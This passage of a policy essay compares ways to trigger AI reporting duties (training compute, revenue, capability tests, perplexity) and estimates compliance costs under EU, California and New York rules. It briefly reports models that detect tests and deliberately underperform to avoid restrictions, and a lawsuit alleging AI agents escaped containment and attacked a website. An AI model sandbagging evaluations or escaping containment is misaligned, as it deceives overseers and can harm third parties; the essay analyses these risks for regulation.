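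Supporters can reply that a well-drafted law would avoid most of this. The EU lists specific uses and exempts many minor tasks. It also gives much of the work to the provider, so one software company can prepare the technical documents for a tool that 100 hospitals use. A deployer can reuse an earlier impact assessment in similar cases. The 2026 amendments extended some of the relief for small companies, such as simpler documents, to companies with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets.

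Even if reporting on high-risk uses costs more in total, it can be proportionate if the reports prevent enough ordinary harm. But someone who opposes reports on models because paperwork hurts small companies cannot easily make this argument. Reports on uses would also burden small lenders and rural hospitals, which have fewer lawyers than a frontier developer and may know very little about the models they use.

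### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or uses. Their example would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They compared this with banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Medicines, by contrast, rarely become riskier after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

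Some risks at an AI company don't come from any single model. A company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a valuable training method. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, so separate reports on them could both be reassuring despite the combined risk. For example, one model might act skilfully without human help but know little about biological weapons, while a weaker one has the missing knowledge.

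A law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that a company could instead disclose "at regular intervals" whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and describe its tests and precautions. Between disclosures, it might have to report any major decision likely to increase a model's abilities substantially or create a serious risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

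A company with eight models would file 32 reports a year if each model needed one every quarter. Filing one report on the whole company each quarter would reduce that to four, and each report could cover a harmless model in a sentence. This partly answers the complaint that fixed schedules treat all models alike. Ball and Ramakrishnan offered the idea as an illustration and did not say how long the interval should be, so their paper does not settle whether quarterly reports are too frequent.

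A spending threshold would protect the start-ups that Perault and Ramaswamy worried about, but spending does not directly measure danger. The threshold would require reports from a company that spent $1 billion on harmless models while exempting one that spent $200 million on a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledged that dangerous abilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier, and admitted that they had no very good answer for regulating them. They were less worried that large companies would split up their spending to stay below the threshold. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, evasion would probably be obvious.

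They also accepted a compromise in which training one sufficiently large model would bring the whole company under the rules. California's law works partly this way, although its heavier duties also depend on revenue.

Officials would still learn little about the hospital's triage tool from a report on the developer, because the developer may never find out that the tool ranks patients badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan limited their proposal to the most advanced general-purpose AI and accepted that some uses might need rules of their own.

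## Whether compute, revenue or capability picks out the risky models

Lawmakers need a measure of risk that they can apply before anyone files a report. Most have chosen training compute or company revenue, which are easy to count but are poor guides to what a model can do. Tests of a model's abilities measure the danger more directly, but developers get the results late and often struggle to interpret them.

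### How developers count compute

The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The factor is six because each token requires about two operations per parameter to predict the next token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks at which larger models do worse, used this method for models that had no published estimate.

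Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the figures. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American one. An official could check the figure against the hardware used. Meta reported about 31 million hours of use on Nvidia chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of full speed, the chips would perform about 4.5 × 10^25 operations in that time. The two estimates differ by less than a fifth, so a developer that understated its compute tenfold would also have to falsify its hardware records.

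Training compute is harder to calculate for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the developer correctly counts only the parameters in use. Counting all of them would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model over the European threshold.

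SB 53 counts the computation used in later training, including reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers, but it does not count the computation that the finished model uses to answer questions.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

In 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, questioned whether training compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, took up Hooker's objections but defended compute as a first filter because developers can measure it early, outsiders can verify it, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler did not think it should determine which safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly describes a model's abilities as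 an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as an even more distant one, though relatively easy to measure.

On this view, compute can justify asking a developer a few questions, but it is a poor basis for demanding a long report every quarter. Since 2024, four developments have weakened the link between compute and capability.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, and the small model picks up some of the larger one's skill. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models made this way, using about 800,000 examples. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the computation used to generate such examples toward the small model's total, but this adds little because generating them takes far less computation than training the larger model did.

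On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, these included models that advanced the frontier, and some were well below that threshold. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another participant pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

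Since September 2024, developers have sold reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The research group Epoch AI, which scores models on an index combining many tests, found that the best scores had since risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models that do not reason this way. Part of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, which counts towards the compute threshold, and part comes from computation spent on each answer, which doesn't. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that this shift poses a fundamental challenge to rules based on the scale of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

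**Specialised biology models.** Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute released in February 2025, was trained on DNA sequences instead of text. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, which works out at 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or about a fiftieth of the American threshold. Its developers still thought misuse likely enough that they kept viruses that infect humans and other animals out of the training data. President Biden's 2023 executive order had set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the Commerce Department's proposal left it out. The state laws cover only foundation models trained on broad data, so a biology model may be exempt however much compute it uses.

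### Whether the thresholds should rise or fall

The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI figures published by Our World in Data. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 19 months. A compute threshold meant to pick out only the most advanced models would have to rise about as fast.

A compute threshold meant to pick out models with a particular dangerous ability would have to fall as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for that ability halves every eight months. If it takes 10^26 operations today, it would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years.

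This partly explains why well-informed people have asked for opposite changes. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice suggested raising the threshold to keep it focused on the most advanced models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53, because it thinks the higher threshold misses capable models. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The recommendation is more credible because it would create extra work for Anthropic.

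It is hard to say how many models are over either line today. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an Epoch AI count of 24 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, and forecasts how the numbers will grow:

| End of year | Models above 10^25 (median forecast) | Models above 10^26 (median forecast, with 90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 |
| 2026 | about 77 | 24 (12 to 38) |
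| 2028 | 165 | 81 (45 to 148) |

These are forecasts from April 2025, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests developers may need less compute than outsiders assumed. Epoch AI has no compute figure for about half of the notable models in its database, including many of the newest leading ones. Its highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Regulators can ask for the missing numbers, but the public can't easily tell whether a threshold covers the intended models.

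Officials have not yet changed either threshold. The Commission can change the European figure without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Removing that power keeps a political choice with elected legislators, but a threshold that could become outdated within two years may then stay in force until they pass a bill.

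### Revenue

SB 53's $500 million revenue test spares universities, non-profits and young companies from the quarterly summaries. It is easy to apply because large companies already have audited accounts, and counting affiliates' revenue stops a group from avoiding the test by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. The test also makes the burden more predictable as a share of revenue. If the duties cost $1 million a year, a company at the threshold would spend 0.2% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million would spend 20%.

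Revenue is a sensible measure of what a company can afford. It is also somewhat related to risk, because a company with high sales probably has many users, and more users mean more opportunities for misuse and accidents. But the relationship is weak for catastrophes, because one user may be enough to cause one. A model that is free to download may also have millions of users while earning its developer almost nothing.

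The revenue test is least reliable for well-funded companies that have not started selling. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Such a company could train a very capable model and use it internally for a year or more without having to send California a quarterly summary. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

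The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have covered such a company, because it applied, as FPF explains, to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. Developers spend on compute before they have sales, so this spending is a better early sign of a powerful model than revenue is. New York dropped this test when it adopted California's thresholds, which made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states but left such companies out.

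### Capability tests

A capability threshold applies when a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how it was made. To set one, officials or developers choose a type of harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, and identify the skills an attacker would need. They then write tasks that require those skills and decide what score counts as dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation wanted capability thresholds in 2024, and the federal government's classified benchmark already serves as one.

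Leading developers already do much of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's abilities, safeguards and autonomous behaviour. A law could use such results to trigger duties, but the developer would then be assessing whether those duties apply to it. Official standards would help, but the European Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

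Even a careful test gives only an approximate score. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o3 model at 147 on its index, with a 90% confidence interval of about 145 to 149. On a similar index that Anthropic uses internally, o3 scores 149. If a law set the threshold at 148, OpenAI would have to report on o3 under Anthropic's index but not under Epoch AI's.

#### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use. It may also deliberately do badly if it infers that a high score would lead to restrictions. Either way, the model would look safer than it is. The problem is likely to get worse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" in coming models (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

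A developer can also get a low score by putting little effort into testing its model. Testers often need to give a model tools, time and several attempts to find out what it can do, and a developer that hopes to stay below a threshold has little reason to do this thoroughly.

#### Tests that become too easy

A capability test is most useful when a model fails it. A model that can't answer basic questions about virology probably can't help much with a biological weapon, but one that answers them all may or may not be dangerous, and testers need a harder test to find out.

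Even tests designed to last have become too easy for current models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model can complete half the time. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* says that METR's older benchmark has mostly stopped being informative about time horizons. If the longest tasks in a benchmark take a person 16 hours and a model completes nearly all of them, testers know that its time horizon is above 16 hours but not whether it is 20 or 200, so a legal threshold of 40 hours would be impossible to apply.

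#### Laboratory trials that disagree with written tests

Written tests can also exaggerate the danger. Frontier models have outscored experts on tests of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, but answering a question is different from growing cells in a dish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether the skill carried over by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. The tasks together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

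The models made no significant difference to the main result. About 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. But only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so it is weak evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. A law that relied on written tests would probably have covered these models, but one that required a significant effect in the laboratory would have exempted them.

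Trials like this one are also slow. The novices worked in the summer of 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. A threshold that depended on laboratory trials would usually classify a model months after people had started using it.

### Perplexity as a shortcut

Pachocki (November 2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model with a perplexity of two is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

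OpenAI's loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expected further major new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed limits that developers would agree not to cross until they could monitor AI better, not a reporting rule. But if developers could use loss to decide when to stop, they could presumably also use it to decide when to report. Loss has an advantage over ordinary tests because a model can't easily run out of text to predict.

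In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit (Kaplan, 2026).

The most serious problem with using loss is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. On Epoch AI's similar index, that gap would represent about a year of progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

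Lorica (2026) makes the same point using GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Ivanov, extends the evidence beyond a few OpenAI models. It estimates that, at a fixed perplexity, reasoning models with downloadable weights still improve 52% as fast as the best such models overall. A reporting threshold based on perplexity would therefore exempt increasingly capable models over time, even if officials never changed it.

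Kaplan's next objection was that a developer could very easily worsen a model's loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, gave an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on text that contains one, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick immediately, but detecting subtler ones might require an expert to read the developer's code and data.

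Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. This objection matters less for reporting, because a developer might redesign its training to avoid a ban but would be unlikely to do so to avoid a short quarterly summary.

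Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because each developer measures it on its own private code and, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.75. That difference is about as large as the improvement OpenAI reported between GPT-3.5 and the models that began solving open problems. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts, and they support perplexity limits despite the flaws.

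Kaplan wanted developers to track the abilities of the fully trained model, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, as well as loss. These are more directly related to the danger than loss is, but measuring them requires capability tests, whose results are uncertain.

### The measures compared

The ratings below are rough judgments based on the evidence above. "Early" means before a developer starts using or selling the model.

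| Measure | Available early | Easy to check | Hard to game | Fits actual danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good: developers plan it in advance | Fair: records exist, but developers keep them private | Fair: distillation reduces the count | Poor, and getting worse |
| Revenue | Good: known before training, though up to a year old | Good: companies have audited accounts | Good: affiliates count | Poor: mainly shows who can afford to report |
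| Capability tests | Poor: require a largely trained model | Poor: officials must repeat the tests | Poor: developers can test half-heartedly | Fair: the closest to danger, but uncertain |
| Perplexity | Fair: known after pretraining | Poor without a shared set of texts | Poor without auditors | Fair to poor: misses later training |

The measures that are easiest to apply track risk least closely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that compute and capability thresholds have different functions and cannot replace each other. Compute can identify developers whose models are worth testing, and the tests can then show which of those models need more attention. This arrangement would still miss a dangerous model below the compute threshold, because nobody would be required to test it.

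### Harmless models that must report and dangerous ones that need not

Llama 3.1 405B is a reasonable example of a model that a compute threshold covers unnecessarily. It was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold, so the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. But it is weak by the standards of 2026, and anyone who wanted help with an attack could find a better model. Meta could ask the Commission to accept that the model poses no such risk, but making that case would also take work.

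Compute can rank models badly. QwQ-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in March 2025, has about 32 billion parameters. Alibaba trained the underlying model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total. Yet QwQ solved about 80% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest in Alibaba's tests, while Llama solved about 23% in DeepSeek's. Bommasani and colleagues included QwQ in their list of notable frontier models that month. Under the European presumption, Llama is covered despite its lower score, while QwQ is covered only if the Commission designates it.

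Missing a dangerous model could do far more harm. The 2026 Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are the clearest example of highly capable models outside the American thresholds. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer in California because of a larger model, but SB 53 requires release reports and quarterly summaries only for models above the threshold. Anthropic could legally omit the smaller models from these reports, although it publishes system cards for them anyway.

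McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had also fallen outside the rules because they relied on a compute threshold of 10^26 alone. The Rupture Brief describes a California lawsuit alleging that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and attacked the site for more than two days. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved, so McCandlish's claim is hard to check. If it is right, the threshold excluded the kind of event that supporters of reporting most want governments to hear about.

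Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would miss fewer risky models but require more unnecessary reports. On the 2025 forecast, it would cover about 53 more models at the end of 2026. With the earlier invented figures, and a cost of $1 million a year for each model, the change would be worthwhile if the added models together had more than about a 5% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Most of them would probably be older or weaker than frontier models, but a few might be as capable as the 2026 Claude models, and most of the benefit would come from covering those few.

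A lower threshold would be less effective for capable open-weight models from abroad. DeepSeek's R1, which Bommasani and colleagues also listed, was built on DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so even a threshold of 10^25 would probably exempt it. If California covered such a model, it might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the state. It also could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

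American developers can fairly complain about this, because they would bear the cost of reporting while foreign competitors with similar models might not. But the government needs a developer's report less when the weights are public, since its own testers can download and examine the model without permission. The American institute did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Testing can show what the model can do, but not what the developer plans to train next or how it uses unreleased models. For closed models, officials depend on the developer for all of this information.

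## What the reports cost developers and governments

When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024, it estimated that they would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. It did not explain in its Federal Register notice how it reached that total, or convert it into dollars. The department expected at most 15 companies to report.

### Working through the official estimate

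If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend 333 hours a year, or about 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks' work for one person. If only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours a year. Fewer companies would mean more hours for each, so 333 hours is the lowest average the estimate allows, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) described it as the maximum the bureau expected.

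The table shows costs at an assumed $150 per hour of staff time and compares them with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer under the state laws.

| Assumption | Hours per company | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official total, 15 companies | 333 | $50,000 | 0.01% |
| Official total, five companies | 1,000 | $150,000 | 0.03% |
| Ten times the official total, 15 companies | 3,333 | $500,000 | 0.1% |

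The hourly rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, since a compliance officer costs much less than $150 an hour and an outside lawyer may cost far more. But the cost would reach 1% of revenue only if the bureau had underestimated the hours a hundredfold.

These figures are also low compared with the $1 million a year in the earlier invented examples. If reports prevented 1% of disasters that each cost $100 billion, a duty that cost each developer $50,000 a year would break even if the yearly chance of disaster were one in 20,000. At $500,000 a year, the chance would have to be one in 2,000. A tenfold mistake about the hours therefore matters less than the disagreement about the risk, because informed people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 1,000 or more.

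### Whether 5,000 hours was too low

The trade associations thought the bureau had badly underestimated the work. CCIA wrote that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the time and resources involved, and SIIA (2024) called quarterly reporting "considerably more time-intensive than estimated". The Chamber reached the same conclusion after surveying its members. None of the three gave its own figure, though they probably could have, because some companies had answered the bureau's compulsory survey in January 2024 and knew how long a similar set of questions had taken.

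There is still good reason to doubt the official estimate of 5,000 hours. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors examined 200 estimates of paperwork burden and found that agencies often relied on one analyst's judgment. One agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million, and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors went in both directions, the review is no reason to assume that the true figure is higher than 5,000 hours.

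AEI also reported an outside estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. At $150 an hour, that would be 3,800 to 5,400 hours, or 11 to 16 times the official average. The estimate came from Peko Wan, the chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, and AEI did not explain the calculation.

The article then gives estimates from three chatbots that were asked to play a compliance officer and predict the hours needed in the first year. ChatGPT answered 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. The article concludes that chatbots consistently predicted higher costs than officials did. This is hardly true for the Commerce Department's proposal, since ChatGPT's answer was below the official average and Grok's was only 14% above it. None of the chatbots had filed such a report, so their answers are guesses at what a compliance officer would estimate.

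### A European estimate for frontier models

The most detailed estimate for frontier developers is in the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by the non-profit The Future Society. In December 2023, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, The Future Society calculated what the European Parliament's version would cost the developer of a general-purpose model. It chose that version as the strictest under discussion.

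For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimated:

- €644,000 for extra testing by the developer's own staff;
- €410,000 for outside evaluators;
- €360,000 for technical documents and a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how the company works.

The total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the roughly €2 billion the group estimated a developer would have to invest to build the model. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the total falls to about €820,000, but the share rises to 1.34% because the investment falls much faster. These figures are relevant to proposals to lower the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, because they imply that a model with a tenth of the compute would still cost about 70% as much to bring into compliance.

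The percentages are probably too low. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips as part of the investment in a single model, although a developer can use the same chips for several. If five models shared them, the cost of compliance at 10^26 operations would be about 0.3% of the investment in each. The group also wanted stricter rules, so it had as much interest in a low figure as the trade associations had in a high one. Still, it assumed that the developer would pay San Francisco salaries and have to repeat a failed first evaluation, both of which raise the estimate.

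Most of the €1.4 million would pay for tests, which the Commerce Department's proposal did not require. The Future Society took its estimate for paperwork, about a quarter of the total, from the European Commission's 2021 study of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It judged that general-purpose models were more complex but that the Parliament's paperwork rules for them were less strict, so these differences would roughly cancel out. Nobody had measured the cost of paperwork for a frontier model. The €1.4 million also covers only one round of compliance per model, whereas the Code of Practice that the EU later adopted calls for updates every six months for some models.

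### Costs for ordinary businesses

The much larger cost estimates in the debate usually concern other companies. AEI warned that AI regulation could cost "billions of dollars across the economy" in an article mostly about California's privacy rules, which apply to about 52,000 businesses. Economists who studied those rules for the state estimated that a business would need 120 hours for its first risk assessment, at an average of $56.40 an hour, for a total of $6,768. If every business had to do one, the assessments would cost $354 million. Rules on automated decisions, such as software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job, would cost a business another $22,000 to $33,000 in the first year.

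These businesses need not have trained a frontier model. The total is large because there are so many of them, and a law that covers 15 developers can't lead to a total that large. The cost can still be harder for each business to bear than for a large developer. A business with $5 million in revenue would spend about 0.8% of it if it had to pay for both a risk assessment and the most expensive software changes, compared with 0.01% for the large developer in the first example.

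AEI's long-term totals also need caution. Using the state's assumptions, it estimated that the risk assessments would cost between $4 billion and $7 billion over ten years. But the yearly figures it quotes, $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, add up to less than $800 million over that period.

| Estimate | Who would pay | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
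| Commerce Department, 2024 | Up to 15 developers and owners of large computing clusters | Quarterly reports | 5,000 hours a year in total |
| Chatbots, in AEI | Each company under the same proposal | First year of compliance | 280, 380 and 1,140 hours |
| Peko Wan, in AEI | Each company under the same proposal | Yearly compliance | $570,000 to $815,500 |
| The Future Society | Developer of a general-purpose model | Extra tests, outside evaluation and documents, per model | €0.8 million to €1.4 million |
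| California's economists, in AEI | Each of up to 52,000 ordinary businesses | First privacy risk assessment | $6,768 |

### Added cost and total cost

A law's cost includes only the extra work it causes. Suppose a developer already spends $10 million a year testing its models and publishing the results, and a new law requires this work plus summaries for the state that cost another $200,000. The law costs the developer $200,000 a year, not $10.2 million, because the developer would still spend the $10 million if the law were repealed.

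Experts on the AI Act disagreed over the same distinction in 2021. The Center for Data Innovation's estimate for high-risk systems included a quality management system costing hundreds of thousands of euros. European Commission staff replied that most companies making such systems already had one, so counting it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Either side could be right about a particular company, since an established maker of medical devices would already have a quality management system but a new software company might have to build one.

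Frontier developers resemble the established company. In a letter supporting SB 53, quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It cited its own safety framework and system cards, and similar work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Pozza and colleagues report that under New York's law, a developer can meet the duty to publish a report with each release by including the information in a card it already produces.

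The quarterly summaries more clearly add to what developers already do. Anthropic's examples of existing practice were documents written for the public, and a developer that assesses the risks of internal use still has to write up its findings for an outside office. But if it has already done the assessment, summarising the findings shouldn't take long.

The law's added cost will grow if, as Anthropic warned, competition would otherwise push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If a developer would have halved a $10 million programme without the law, the law costs it $5 million plus the expense of the summaries. That $5 million also pays for safety work the public would otherwise have lost, so critics who count the spending should count the work too. Supporters can't claim both that the law merely records existing practice and that it preserves that practice at no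 cost.

### What an estimate in hours leaves out

The few specialists who can test a model for dangerous abilities may have to help with the report, and an hour of their time may be worth far more to a developer than their pay. A team of five works about 2,500 hours a quarter. If that team did all the reporting work, it would lose about 3% of its time by the official estimate. If the true burden were ten times the estimate, it would lose about a third, and the developer might well release its models with less testing. In practice, lawyers and other staff would do part of the work.

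**Delay.** A developer with revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day. If a new model raised sales by a fifth, each day's delay would cost about $270,000, more than five times the yearly cost of the official 333 hours. A quarterly report should rarely cause such a delay, because its due date does not depend on the release and the developer does not have to wait for an answer. The duty to publish a report before or at the time of a release is more likely to cause delay, because the developer cannot legally release the model until it has finished the report.

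In a joint letter on SB 53, the business groups CCIA, CalChamber and TechNet complained that a developer could face a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". That is 20 times the yearly cost of the official 333 hours of staff time. If each quarterly summary had a one in 100 chance of leading to the maximum fine, the expected cost would be $40,000 a year, almost as much as the staff time. The groups asked that developers get at least 60 days to correct a mistake before the state could fine them. Legislators did not add that period, but they had already cut the maximum fine from $10 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

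A developer that fears a fine may have its lawyers spend days removing anything from a summary that could later be used against the company. The summary would then cost more to produce and give the state less information.

A leak is unlikely but could cost more than everything else on the list. Suppose a developer would lose $500 million if its test results and security plans were stolen, and the chance of someone stealing them from a government office is one in 1,000 each year. The expected loss would be $500,000 a year, ten times the official cost in staff time. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government-held information. The three business groups told California's legislators that without "ironclad safeguards" the summaries could make the public less safe.

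How much a thief would gain from stealing a report depends on what it contains. Developers' answers to the Commerce Department's questions about the security of model weights would have been very useful to someone trying to steal the weights. In a California summary, a developer could report that it had found a serious risk without explaining how to exploit it. Less sensitive reports cost less to protect, but they also give officials less information.

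### Filing in several places

Three states will soon require quarterly summaries, and secrets could leak from each additional office that receives them. The extra writing could be modest if a developer can adapt one summary for all three states. Suppose the first summary takes 80 hours each quarter and adapting it takes ten hours for each of the other two states. The developer would spend 400 hours a year, compared with 320 for one state. If each state required its own assessment in its own form, and each took 80 hours, the developer would spend 960.

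So far the states have chosen the cheaper arrangement of aligning their laws. When Governor Hochul signed New York's original law, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the later amendments met her concerns by following California's law. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois now form a coherent system. That weakens the common complaint that state laws form a patchwork, at least for frontier developers. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150, but few of them concerned reports on frontier models.

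JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* warns that New York's law requires more of companies already preparing for California's, partly because its deadline for incident reports is shorter. A company that has to tell New York within three days must have staff ready to investigate that quickly, so California's longer deadline does little to reduce its workload. If New York's oversight office designed its own detailed form for the quarterly summaries, developers would have to do much of the work twice.

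A developer has to write a separate model report for the EU's AI Office. It can reuse the test results behind its American summaries, but it can't send the summaries themselves, because they cover only internal use.

A federal law could replace the state filings with a single one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Dunne, it would turn the three states' approach into a national system and override other state laws. It would also require independent organisations, licensed by the federal government, to assess large developers' models. An outside assessment can easily cost more than filing a few extra copies of a summary, so developers' costs could rise even with fewer filings, though most of the additional money would pay for checking.

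### What governments spend

Analyses for California's legislators estimated what SB 53 would cost the state but not what it would cost developers. In August 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to receive incident reports and enforce the law. The legislature later gave the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which might need several million dollars a year, plus the cost of setting up a computer system, according to the final analysis.

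The governor proposed spending less in the 2026–27 budget. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services to set up channels for incident reports and quarterly summaries. The Department of Justice still sought eight positions and $2.2 million, although it would no longer receive the reports. Another of the committee's agendas lists one manager at the Department of Technology and $360,000 for temporary help, mainly to review whether the law's definitions still cover the right developers.

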